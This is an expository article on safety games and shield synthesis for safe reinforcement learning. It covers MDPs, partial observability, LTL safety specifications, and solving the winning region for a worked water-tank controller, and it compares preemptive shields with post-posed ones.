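# Safety games on Markov decision processes with limited observation

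## Safety requirements, decision processes and games

A safety game is a two-player game between a controller and its environment. The controller wins if the play never leaves a given set of safe states, and loses as soon as it does. Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, solve such games to obtain controllers that meet a requirement whatever the environment does. The same solution can serve as a shield, a component that lets another agent choose actions and intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation. That agent may be a program still learning by trial and error, since the guarantee does not depend on how much it has learned.

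Setting up a safety game requires a model of the system, a rule precise enough for a machine to check, and an exact description of what the controller can observe.

### Processes with chance and hidden states

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and a finite set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, each transition also has a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later ones given less weight.

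*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The drone can fly north, east, south or west, but a south-west wind makes the outcome uncertain. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability p. With probability 1 − p, the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, where there is a building.

An agent in an MDP knows the current state, but an agent in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) receives only an observation that depends on the state, and several states may produce the same observation. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives an example with four states and a single action. From state 0, the process moves to state 1 or state 2. It never leaves state 2. From state 1, it may stay there or move to state 3, the only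 unsafe state. States 0, 1 and 2 produce the same observation, and state 3 produces a different one.

An agent in this process can observe for a long time without knowing for certain which state it is in. Suppose that states 1 and 2 are equally likely at first, and that state 1 leads to state 3 with probability one half at every step. After ten steps without an accident, the probability of being in state 1 has fallen below one in a thousand. The agent's belief, which is its probability distribution over states, has changed considerably, but the belief support, which is the set of states still possible, is still {1, 2}.

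A strategy for an MDP can assign an action to each state. For a POMDP, the strategy has to be observation-based, which means two histories that look the same must lead to the same choice.

### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for requirements on infinite sequences of events. At each step of such a sequence, called a trace, some basic statements are true and the others false. Ordinary logic combines statements about a single step, and four operators reach across time:

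- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

U is the basic operator, since F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ means that F(not φ) is false. Operators can be nested. For example, G(r ∨ X g) means that at every step, either r holds or g holds at the next step.

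Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use LTL to protect a water valve from wear. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds. With one step per second, the rule is

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

A safety specification is a requirement for which every violating trace has a bad prefix, meaning a finite initial sequence that breaks the requirement however the trace continues. One example is the rule that if a valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The sequence open, closed, closed, open is a bad prefix because its fourth entry breaks this rule. An observer of the whole trace can therefore recognise any violation of a safety specification after finitely many steps.

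"The valve eventually opens", written F open, is a liveness property rather than a safety property, because no finite trace can establish a failure. However long the valve has stayed shut, it may still open later. Adding a deadline turns such a requirement into a safety specification, as in the review's example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. In *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis*, Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues (2017) defend the restriction to safety because, in many applications, a promise that something good will happen is of little use without a deadline.

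Testing whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety specification is computationally hard (PSPACE-complete), but there is a quick sufficient test. The test pushes all negations inward until they stand directly in front of basic statements. If no U remains, as with the valve rule, the formula is safe.

A safety automaton does the checking. It is a finite machine that reads the trace one entry at a time, and it leaves its safe states exactly when the rule breaks. For the valve rule, four safe states and an error state are enough:

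| Current state | Next entry "open" | Next entry "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| Free (start) | Open | Free |
| Open | Open | Closed for 1 s |
| Closed for 1 s | Error | Closed for 2 s |
| Closed for 2 s | Error | Free |
| Error | Error | Error |

The machine records only the part of the past that is still relevant to the rule. Even so, Zhu and colleagues point out that the number of states can, in the worst case, grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

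### What the process is, what the agent sees, what the shield sees

The full state of the process is often too detailed for the automaton to use, or unavailable to it. The automaton therefore reads the value f(s) that an observation function f assigns to each true state s. Alshiekh and colleagues call f an observer function and its values labels. For the limits on the water level in their tank, they use three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. Levels of 12 and 47.3 litres are different states with the same label.

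The agent observes the full state of the MDP and, in one version of the set-up, the shield's internal state as well. The shield observes only the label and the action. It does not need the rest of the state, because the designer chose the labels to leave out what has no bearing on safety. This can greatly reduce what the shield has to track. For example, a drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address, though both may matter to the agent.

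In a POMDP, the observations may omit the information that a safety rule depends on. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger call an objective visible if the observations alone determine whether a run meets it. In their four-state example, "never enter state 3" is visible because state 3 has its own observation. If state 3 looked the same as the other states, the process could break the rule without anyone noticing.

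An agent may need memory to follow a safety rule even when the rule depends only on what it can observe. Two hidden states can look the same but call for different actions, and the agent can then tell them apart only from the history. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shield. A perfect-perception shield works from the true state, while an imperfect-perception shield maps the whole history of actions and observations to a set of permitted actions. In practice, the latter keeps a running summary of the uncertainty instead of the full history. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2009 that memory exponential in the number of states is always enough, and sometimes necessary, to keep a safety rule with probability one in a POMDP.

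### The safety game

In the form that Alshiekh and colleagues use, a safety game has a finite set of game states, a starting state, and a subset F of safe states. In each round, the environment picks a label l, the controller sees it and picks an action a, and a transition function δ moves the game from its current state g to δ(g, l, a). Play continues forever, and the controller wins if the game never leaves F. The game states combine the safety automaton with an abstraction, which is a coarse finite model that allows every sequence of labels and actions the real process can produce, and possibly others.

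Some authors let the controller move first. This changes the mathematics only slightly, but the order of moves is part of the model because it determines whether the controller knows the latest label when it acts.

A strategy specifies which action the controller takes in each game state after each label. It is winning if every play that follows it stays in F, whatever the environment chooses. The winning region W is the set of game states from which a winning strategy exists.

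W is usually smaller than F, which is why a game has to be solved. A car speeding towards a cliff has broken no rule while it is still on the road, but past a certain point it can no longer brake in time. In the drone example, cell 4A has no buildings, but it is a losing state because the wind can push the drone into 5B whether it goes north or east. An algorithm finds all such states by working backwards from the unsafe ones.

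From every state in W, and for every label, at least one action leads back into W. The maximally permissive strategy allows all of them:

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

A safe strategy can allow every action that stays in W, because W lies inside F and any play that stays in W forever is therefore safe. It cannot allow any other action, because leaving W lets the environment win. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, cites the classical result that this most permissive strategy is unique wherever it exists, needs no memory beyond the current game state, and can be computed in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses the same strategy as a list of prohibitions, one for each controller move that leaves W.

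This does not work when the agent must reach a goal, because it can keep the goal within reach at every step and still wander forever without getting there. Wandering does not violate a safety requirement, so a shield can leave everything except safety to the agent.

### From probabilities to an adversary

Although an MDP has no opponent, it can be treated as a game against one when a safety rule must hold with probability one. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025) explain why in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*. If some possible run under a strategy breaks the rule, it does so after finitely many steps. The probability of those steps is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive too. For example, if a drone crashes after ten gusts in a row, each with probability 0.001, the product is 10⁻³⁰, so the rule does not hold with probability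 one. Conversely, if no possible run breaks the rule, the probability of a violation is zero.

Safety therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. We can remove the probabilities from the MDP and let an adversary choose among the possible outcomes. When the review's drone flies north from 3A, for example, the environment player can move it to 3B or 4B, and the game is the same whether the wind blows the drone off course half the time or once in a million flights. The argument needs a finite model, or at least a discrete one, because every individual run can have probability zero when states vary continuously.

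The equivalence fails for goals such as reaching a target, which, unlike avoiding a danger, can depend on chance being fair. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this using a 52-card deck with one card missing. A player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as desired, and must finally name the missing card. A player who keeps looking until 51 different cards have appeared and then names the remaining one wins with probability one. But the same card could come up for ever, and an adversary who controlled the shuffle would make that happen.

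Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) observe in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* that the equivalence still holds for safety when information is hidden. In games about reaching a target, a controller that cannot see its opponent's move may need to randomise, because an opponent who knows a fixed plan can always dodge it. Randomising does not help with safety, because if a randomised strategy is safe in every possible run, so is any fixed selection from the actions it might have taken.

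The adversarial view is useful when the modeller knows which outcomes can happen but has no data on how often they do. It helps even more when states are hidden. An algorithm can decide whether a POMDP has a strategy that keeps a safety rule with probability one, though this can take exponential time. Finding the highest achievable probability of safety, however, is undecidable in general.

An absolute shield is cautious because it rules out a route whether the dangerous gust occurs daily or once in a billion times. In the review's comparison of drone shields, the one that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way round a building, which reduced its reward, whereas shields that allowed a few per cent of risk let it pass between the buildings. If some component can fail at any moment and its failure is always fatal, the winning region is empty and no absolute shield exists. The modeller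 then has to lower the requirement or assume that the failure is impossible, in which case the guarantee depends on that assumption.

How excessive this caution is depends on the length of the mission. In a finite MDP with n states whose smallest positive transition probability is η, a run that stays outside the winning region has a chance of at least ηⁿ of violating the safety requirement within any n steps. Its chance of surviving k such stretches is therefore at most (1 − ηⁿ)ᵏ, a bound that Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger use and that tends to zero as k grows. With three states and η = 0.05, the bound is 99.6% over a hundred steps and less than 2% over a hundred thousand. A system that runs for years therefore loses little by treating improbable accidents as inevitable. The same policy may be far too strict for a twenty-minute delivery flight, so some shields use a fixed horizon and a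 permitted level of risk.

### Early history

Alonzo Church asked in 1957 whether a machine could be constructed automatically from a specification of its behaviour. Büchi and Landweber answered in 1969 and Rabin in 1972, and their work grew into the field now called reactive synthesis. Pnueli and Rosner brought temporal logic into the field in 1989. Synthesis from full linear temporal logic (LTL) remained hard in practice, so researchers such as Zhu and colleagues turned to the safety fragment, where the problem reduces to a safety game solvable in time linear in the size of the game graph.

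Control engineers had meanwhile developed something very similar to a shield. In the supervisory control theory of Ramadge and Wonham (1987), a plant produces controllable and uncontrollable events, and a supervisor may disable only the controllable ones to enforce a requirement. Controllable events correspond to actions, and uncontrollable events to environment moves. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) explains that the goal of synthesis is to find the maximally permissive supervisor. Unlike a pure safety game, the theory also requires that the plant can always go on to complete its task.

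In complexity theory, Reif (1984) studied games in which parts of a position are private to one player. *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* showed that, for the hardest of these games, deciding the outcome from a given position is complete for doubly exponential time. For games given as explicit graphs, the problem takes single exponential time, a result that Chatterjee and colleagues (2007) credit to Reif. The extra time comes from tracking sets of possible states instead of single states.

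Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced this sense of the word "shield" in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their shields attached to finished reactive systems and corrected outputs at run time, and they tested the method on two hardware benchmarks and a set of common LTL patterns. They argued that it would scale because the critical properties of a complex system tend to be few and easy to write down, so nobody has to synthesise, or even understand, the rest. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to learning agents, whose inner workings are even harder to verify.

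The 2025 review reports that shields had been used in robotics and autonomous driving, and lists partial observation and multi-agent systems as areas of continuing work. Two papers from late 2026 address the assumptions directly. *RECREG* (2026) notes that building a shield from a known model departs from the usual reinforcement learning setting, where the environment is unknown. One of its modes assumes full knowledge of the transition probabilities and guarantees safety from the start of training. The other learns its safety estimates from experience and has convergence guarantees instead. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) handles hidden information together with infinite sets of states and actions. Its method first learns a compact summary of what the observation history implies for safety, then solves an ordinary safety game over the values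 of that summary.

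## Building and solving the game for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot water tank as their running example. The tank holds 100 litres and loses between 0 and 1 litre per second. The inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. A controller sets the valve once a second. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and to limit wear it must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds.

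A heater keeps the water warm, and the designers do not know how its energy use depends on the water level. The learning agent has to find the way to run the tank that uses the least energy, and the safety game does not include energy. Saving energy can conflict with safety, for Alechina and Logan point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a lecture that uses the same tank, that closing the valve as early as possible may save energy, but the wear rule sometimes forbids this.

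For safety, only the net flow matters. With the valve open, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres in a second. The minimum is 0 because an outflow of 1 cancels an inflow of 1. With the valve closed, the level falls by between 0 and 1 litre in a second.

### From the formula to six states

The specification joins four formulas of linear temporal logic, all of which must hold:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
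- G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))
- G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third formula is the valve rule from the previous section, and the fourth is the same rule with open and closed swapped. A safety automaton for both needs six safe states and an error state. The safe states O1, O2 and O3 represent a valve that has been open for one, two, or at least three seconds, and C1, C2 and C3 represent a valve that has been closed for those times. The run starts in C3, as if the valve had already been closed for at least three seconds.

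| Current state | Next setting "open" | Next setting "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| C3 (free to open) | O1 | C3 |
| O1 | O2 | Error |
| O2 | O3 | Error |
| O3 (free to close) | O3 | C1 |
| C1 | Error | C2 |
| C2 | Error | C3 |

The automaton also moves from any state to the error state if the level is below 1 litre or above 99 litres. This makes it slightly stricter than the formula, which allows any level strictly between 0 and 100 litres, and shifts each of the limits derived below by one litre.

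### Readings and the abstraction

The automaton can detect a violation from three labels (too low, acceptable, too high), but these are too coarse to predict one, since a tank at 50 litres and a tank at 98 have the same label. The game needs a finer observation function, so let f return the level in whole litres, rounded down. The possible readings are 0 to 99, where 99 covers every level from 99 litres to the brim. Reading 0 counts as too low. Reading 99 has to count as too high, because exactly 99 litres is the only acceptable level it covers.

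The abstraction is itself a safety automaton, and every run of the real process must keep it in its safe states. After a reading of k, the next reading can be k, k + 1 or k + 2 if the valve is open, and k − 1 or k if it is closed, except that readings beyond the ends of the scale are excluded. The abstraction leaves out probabilities, the heater and the exact flow at any moment.

Alshiekh and colleagues draw this automaton with a hundred states, one per litre, and mark each arrow with the reading that follows the action. In their formal definition of the game, however, the label comes before the action. An abstraction that fits this definition needs two hundred states, because it must record the last valve setting as well as the last reading. Both determine what can come next. The game does not grow, because the specification automaton also records the valve setting, and pairs of states with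 different valve settings never occur.

### The product game

The game runs both automata side by side. Write Q, δₛ and Fₛ for the states, transition function and safe states of the specification automaton, and M, δₘ and Fₘ for those of the abstraction. A game state is a pair (q, m), and the starting state pairs the two starting states. In each round both automata read the environment's label l and the controller's action a:

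δ((q, m), l, a) = (δₛ(q, l, a), δₘ(m, l, a)).

For the tank, we can write a game state more simply as a reading and a valve state. Suppose the play is in (50, C3), where the environment can announce 49 or 50. If it announces 49 and the controller then opens the valve, the play moves to (49, O1), from which the next reading is 49, 50 or 51. The controller must keep the valve open after any of these readings, because closing it after one second leads to the error state.

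Nothing so far stops the environment from announcing 12 when the last reading was 50. The rules let it, but such a move takes the abstraction out of its safe states, and the definition of a safe game state makes the move worthless. A pair (q, m) is safe if q ∈ Fₛ or m ∉ Fₘ. That gives four cases:

| | Readings fit the abstraction | Readings have departed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification intact | Ordinary state, safe | Paradise, safe |
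| Specification broken | Error, unsafe | Paradise, safe |

Alshiekh and colleagues call the right-hand column the paradise state, because the controller has won for good once the play reaches it. They justify this on the grounds that the controller's task is to work correctly in environments that conform to the abstraction. Without the paradise state, an adversary could empty a half-full tank in one second, and no controller could win. However, if the specification is violated while the readings still fit the abstraction, the play has visited an unsafe state, and the controller has lost even if later readings depart from the abstraction.

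Merging all the pairs on the right into one paradise state and all the error pairs into one error state keeps the game small. The paper misprints the error pairs as F × Q_M, which are the pairs where the specification is intact. They should be the pairs with q ∉ Fₛ and m ∈ Fₘ, where the specification has failed and the abstraction still holds. The merged game has six valve states times a hundred readings, plus the error and paradise states, which gives the 602 states that the paper reports.

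### Shrinking the safe set

To find the winning region, start with all the safe states and keep discarding those that the controller cannot hold:

X₀ = all safe game states

Xᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Xᵢ : for every label l there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Xᵢ }

The procedure stops when a round discards nothing. It must stop, because every earlier round removes at least one state from a finite set.

The remaining states are exactly the winning region W. From any state in W, the controller can answer every label with an action that keeps the game in W, so it can stay safe forever. If a state was removed in round i, the environment had a label there to which every reply led to an unsafe state or to one removed earlier. By choosing such a label each time, the environment can force a violation within i rounds of play. W is the greatest fixed point of the operation, meaning the largest set that the operation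 leaves unchanged.

The search backwards from the unsafe states, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes, is the same computation seen from the other side.

Rechecking every transition in every round takes, at worst, time proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard way to avoid this. For every state and label, the algorithm keeps a count of the actions that still lead into the set. When it removes a state, it lowers the counts for the transitions that led there, and it then removes any state with a count of zero. It handles each transition at most once, so the total time is proportional to the number of transitions. The tank game has about 3,000 transitions, excluding those that start in paradise or lead straight to it, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed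 their shield for it in less than a second.

Solving the game takes time linear in its size, but the game can be very large. Alechina and Logan note that the time to build a shield, and the shield's size, can be doubly exponential in the length of the safety formula, because the formula's automaton can be. The wear rule causes milder growth, since holding each setting for h steps takes 2h valve states. A one-minute hold would need 120.

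In the lecture, the controller moves first and sees the label afterwards, so a state is kept if at least one action stays in the set whatever label follows. The lecture's example has two safe states, 0 and 1, and an unsafe state 2. From state 1, the environment can reach state 2 whichever action the controller picks, so the first round removes state 1. In state 0, the action "stay" keeps the play there, while "go" can lead to state 1. The winning region is therefore {0}, and "stay" is the only safe action. For the tank, both orders of play give the same limits, because in both the controller knows the current level before it acts.

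### The limits for the tank

Applied to the 600 ordinary states, the procedure finishes quickly:

| Round | Open-valve states that drop out | Closed-valve states that drop out | Ordinary states left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1, O2, O3 at readings 0, 97, 98, 99 | C1, C2, C3 at readings 0, 1, 99 | 579 |
| 2 | O1, O2 at readings 95, 96 | C1, C2 at reading 2 | 573 |
| 3 | O1 at readings 93, 94 | C1 at reading 3 | 570 |
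| 4 | none | none | 570 |

The first round removes the states in which the next reading can break a limit, such as 97 litres with the valve open, where the next reading may be 99. The wear rule begins to matter in the second round. At 95 litres with the valve in state O1, the next reading may be 97, and the controller will still have to keep the valve open. In O3 it could close the valve, so no more O3 states are removed after the first round. By the third round the procedure has covered the whole holding period, and no more states need to be removed.

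Simple arithmetic gives the same result. If the controller opens the valve at level x, the valve stays open for three seconds, with inflow of up to 2 litres per second and possibly no outflow. The level is certain to stay within 99 litres only if x + 3 × 2 ≤ 99, so the controller must not open the valve above 93 litres. If it closes the valve at level x, there is no inflow for three seconds, while up to 1 litre per second drains away. This is safe only if x − 3 × 1 ≥ 1, so the controller must not close the valve below 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same two limits.

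On a gauge that rounds down, a reading of 93 can mean a level of almost 94 litres. The upper limit therefore rules out opening the valve at that reading, so 92 is the highest reading at which the controller may open it.

The winning region also contains two limits on leaving the valve alone, which are easy to overlook:

| Valve | New reading | What the controller may do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for at least 3 s | 1 | Open |
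| Closed for at least 3 s | 2 to 92 | Either |
| Closed for at least 3 s | 93 to 98 | Keep closed |
| Open for at least 3 s | 1 to 3 | Keep open |
| Open for at least 3 s | 4 to 96 | Either |
| Open for at least 3 s | 97 or 98 | Close |

During a holding period the controller has no choice. The limits ensure that it always has an allowed move. If it opens the valve at reading 92, the reading is at worst 98 three seconds later, and it may then close the valve again. If it closes the valve at 4, the reading falls at worst to 1, where it may open the valve.

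An agent can therefore experiment freely between 4 and 92 litres, which is most of the tank's range, as long as it respects the holding times. A much slower valve could make the game unwinnable. If the controller had to keep each setting for h seconds, the highest reading at which it could open the valve would be 98 − 2h. With h = 48 this reading is 2, and the game is still winnable. With h = 49 there is no safe reading at which the controller can open the valve, and every ordinary state is losing because the tank runs dry if the valve never opens. The algorithm would then return a winning region that contains only paradise.

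### A coarser gauge

Suppose the gauge shows the level only to the nearest 10 litres. A reading of 80 then means any level from 75 to just under 85. Readings of 0 and 100 must count as violations because each includes some forbidden levels, so the controller has to keep the tank between 5 and 95 litres.

The simplest abstraction for this gauge stores only the last reading and the valve setting. With the valve open, it has to allow the reading to rise by 10 in any second, because the true level at a reading of 80 may have been 84.9. It also has to allow another rise of 10 a second later. The water cannot rise 20 litres in two seconds, but the abstraction cannot rule this out because it doesn't store earlier readings. Over three seconds, the adversary in the game can raise or lower the reading by 30. The controller may therefore open the valve only at readings of 60 or less, and close it only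 at readings of 40 or more.

A better abstraction uses the same gauge but also tracks the lowest and highest levels that fit the history. This range is the controller's belief support. If the highest possible level is below 89 litres, opening the valve is safe because the level will still be below 95 three seconds later. This condition always holds when the gauge reads 80. It also holds at a reading of 90 if the controller closed the valve at the moment the gauge changed from 80 to 90, because the level was below 87 then and cannot have risen since.

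| Observation and memory | May open the valve at true levels | May close the valve at true levels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole litres | below 93 | 4 and above |
| Nearest 10 litres, last reading only | below 65 | 35 and above |
| Nearest 10 litres, range of possible levels | below 85, and up to 89 if the history shows it | 15 and above, and down to 8 if the history shows it |

The coarse gauge gives a smaller game. With the simple abstraction, the game has 68 states (eleven readings times six valve states, plus error and paradise) instead of 602. In exchange, the designer can't use a large part of the tank.

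Acting more often can restrict the controller in a similar way. If the controller sets the valve ten times a second but still reads whole litres, the three-second hold becomes thirty steps. An abstraction that stores only the last reading has to allow a change of one litre at every step, so the adversary can again move the level by 30 litres. The highest reading at which the controller may open the valve falls from 92 to 68, even though the tank, pump and gauge are unchanged.

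The three original labels are enough to state the safety rule but too coarse for any controller to keep it, even with unlimited memory. Suppose the controller knows the starting level exactly and from then on sees only "acceptable". Each second with the valve closed widens the range of possible levels by one litre, and each second with it open widens the range by two. The acceptable band is 98 litres wide, so within 99 seconds at most, some level consistent with everything the controller has seen lies outside the band. The environment can therefore break the rule against any strategy.

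### When the abstraction leaves something out

If the abstraction allows behaviour that the real tank never shows, the tank remains safe but the controller loses some freedom. For example, a designer who assumes that up to 3 litres per second might drain away, when the true maximum is 1, gets a lower limit of 10 litres for closing the valve instead of 4. If the abstraction omits something the tank can do, the safety guarantee no longer applies to the tank.

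A pressure surge might briefly push 3 litres per second through the valve. Suppose the controller opens the valve at reading 90, which the solution allows, and a second later the gauge shows 93. The abstraction allowed at most 92, so the play enters paradise. Every action from there leads back to paradise, which belongs to the winning region, so the formula for allowed actions permits all of them. A shield that follows the formula literally will never block anything again. It will let the agent fill the tank until it overflows. It will also let the agent flip the valve every second, although the wear rule doesn't depend on the flow rate and the controller could have obeyed that rule during any surge.

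Alechina and Logan call the decision to count these states as safe a "debatable choice". It is hard to avoid in the game itself, because a controller that had to stay safe even after impossible readings could not win. How the shield responds to a departure at run time is a separate decision. In the surge example, a shield could accept the new reading and continue from (93, O2), which is a winning state. The tank would be safe again provided the surge was over.

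This would not work after a surge from 92 to 95, because (95, O2) is a losing state. The controller would have to close the valve early and break the wear rule, or keep it open and risk an overflow. Most people would rather wear out the valve than risk an overflow, but the formula joins the rules with "and" without ranking them.

A departure from the abstraction does not always leave time to react. Suppose the tank is at 2 litres with the valve closed, which is a winning state, and a cracked pipe drains both litres in one second. The reading drops from 2 to 0, so the process departs from the abstraction and violates the specification in the same step. The game counts this as a win for the controller.

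However, some departures from the assumed physical ranges are harmless. The guarantee depends on the sequence of readings, so it still holds as long as the readings stay within what the abstraction allows. For example, an inflow of 2.3 litres per second that takes the tank from 50.2 to 52.5 litres produces the readings 50 and 52, which the abstraction allows.

A more dangerous mistake is to write the goal into the model. Suppose a modeller leaves out reading 99 because the tank should never be that full. In the resulting game, an open valve at 98 litres can lead only to reading 98 again or to paradise. The upper limit disappears, so the solver reports that the controller may open the valve at any level. Nothing in the output looks wrong, and a designer might well mistake the larger winning region for an improvement.

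Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues discuss the general problem in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014). Synthesis usually asks for a system that satisfies "assumptions → guarantees", and a broken assumption makes this implication true whatever the system does next. One of their examples is a flight control system built for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If a 100th plane arrives, the system may stop serving all of them and still satisfy its specification. A system may even cause an assumption to fail. They compare this to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one in the closing minutes.

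The tank controller can do the same if the modeller specifies no reading that can follow an open valve at 98 litres. Opening the valve there then leads to paradise with certainty, so the solver rates it as perfectly safe. A correct abstraction prevents this because the real process always produces some reading, and the abstraction allows every reading the process can produce.

Bloem and colleagues review several ways to make a controller degrade more gracefully. One is k-resilience, which requires the system to keep its guarantees through an episode of up to k violations of the assumptions, provided it has enough undisturbed time to recover before the next episode. For the tank, tolerating one surge of 3 litres per second in each holding period would lower the highest reading for opening the valve from 92 to 91. Other methods add recovery moves to a finished controller, or count how badly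 each side has broken its obligations and keep the two in proportion. They find that each method has shortcomings. For example, those that optimise for the worst case can perform needlessly badly when the environment is cooperative.

The hardware shields of 2015 had a fallback for a related problem, errors by the system they protected. If a second error arrives while such a shield is still recovering from the first, it enters what Bloem and colleagues call a fail-safe mode, in which it keeps enforcing the critical rules but no longer tries to interfere as little as possible. A tank shield could respond similarly to a departure from its abstraction, by raising an alarm and enforcing whatever it still can. The alarm needs no extra monitoring, since the shield already follows the abstraction and so detects the first reading that does not fit. For drones, the 2025 review suggests a fixed emergency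 action such as landing. No valve setting keeps the tank safe for ever, but closing the valve at 50 litres leaves at least 49 seconds for someone to intervene, as long as the outflow is still within its assumed range.

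## Shields for learning agents in grid worlds, a driving simulation and an Atari game

Building a shield consists mostly of solving the safety game. The shield is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the agent and uses the solved game as a lookup table. It tracks the current game state g, reads the latest label l, and checks which actions a lead to a state δ(g, l, a) in the winning region W. Alshiekh and colleagues describe placing the shield either before or after the agent's choice of action.

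### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from:

λ(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }.

The shield is the maximally permissive strategy. The agent picks one of the actions it allows, and the shield uses that action to update its state.

A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and checks the choice afterwards. Its output is a single action for the environment to carry out:

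λ(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and otherwise a′,

where a′ is a safe action fixed in advance for that situation. The shield updates its state with the action it puts out, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

Suppose the water tank's reading is 95 and the valve has been closed for a while. A preemptive shield offers only "closed", and a post-posed shield changes "open" to "closed". When there are only two actions, the replacement is always the other one. When there are more, an arbitrary a′ may be a poor choice for the agent, so Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranking. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and picks an unranked one only if every ranked action is unsafe. An agent that ranks all its actions therefore gets the safe action it ranks highest, as it would with a preemptive shield.

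A preemptive shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions as input. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that several common algorithms have "masked" versions that do this. A post-posed shield works with any algorithm, even with a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, replacing the agent's actions complicates learning.

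### Rewards after a correction

Suppose the agent proposes "open" at 95 litres and the shield closes the valve instead. The environment returns a reward for closing, which the agent can credit to "closed". It is less obvious what the agent should record for "open".

Alshiekh and colleagues suggest giving the unsafe action that the shield replaced either a penalty or the same reward as the executed action. With a penalty, the agent learns that opening the valve at this level is bad without flooding anything. With a copied reward, it learns that "open" and "closed" are equally good at this level, which is true as long as the shield is in place. Both schemes also work when the agent ranks several actions. If all k ranked actions are unsafe, the agent can update its estimates for k + 1 actions in one step, counting the executed action.

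Under both schemes, the shield has to stay on after training. A copied reward gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe actions, and a penalty discourages them but doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them. An agent that has never crashed has also had little opportunity to learn what leads to a crash. In the snake game experiments in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), once the shield was removed, policies trained with it performed worse and violated safety more often than policies trained without one.

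Evidence on the best reward scheme is mixed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared four schemes on a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. The scheme that performed best and led to the fewest interventions subtracted a penalty from the reward and recorded the result only for the action the agent proposed. Recording the executed action as well, as Alshiekh and colleagues do, reduced performance when the shield replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones.

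This seems to conflict with the 2025 review's advice to tie the reward to the action the shield chose. The type of algorithm may explain part of the difference. On-policy algorithms learn from the choices of their current policy, and a replacement action is not one of those choices. Krasowski and colleagues expect crediting the executed action to suit off-policy algorithms better, since these can learn from actions their current policy did not choose.

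### Why the shield is correct and never gets stuck

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent, the shield and the MDP can never jointly produce a run that breaks the specification. They also prove that the shield never reaches a stuck state, where it allows no action at all. The proof has four steps:

1. The play starts in W. (If it does not, no shield exists for this game.)
2. From every state in W, and for every label, some action leads back into W. The shield therefore always has an action to allow, and the play stays in W.
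3. Every state in W is a safe game state, so at each step either the specification is intact or the readings have departed from the abstraction.
4. The abstraction allows everything the real MDP can do, so the readings never depart from it. The specification therefore stays intact.

These steps don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the result holds for a trained network, an untrained one, and a program designed to cause an accident. It does require that the shield receive the correct label in time and that the system be able to carry out every action in the game. For example, if the valve jams open, a shield whose only safe action is "closed" cannot keep the system safe.

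### What "minimal interference" means

A shield that allowed only one safe action in each state would also be correct, but the agent would have nothing left to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove that their shield blocks an action only if there is some MDP, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which allowing that action would make a violation possible whatever the agent did next.

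The proof constructs this MDP so that its states record the state of the abstraction and the latest label, and every label that the abstraction allows next is equally likely. Any finite sequence of labels that the abstraction allows therefore has a positive probability. The shield blocked the action because the environment player could force a violation after it. A violation of a safety specification takes only finitely many steps, so the same steps have a positive probability in the constructed MDP.

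If the agent opens the tank's valve at a reading of 93, the reading in the constructed MDP then rises by 0, 1 or 2 each second, with probability one third each. Three rises of 2 in a row have probability 1/27 and bring the reading to 99, which breaks the upper limit. The agent cannot avoid this by closing the valve early, because that breaks the wear rule.

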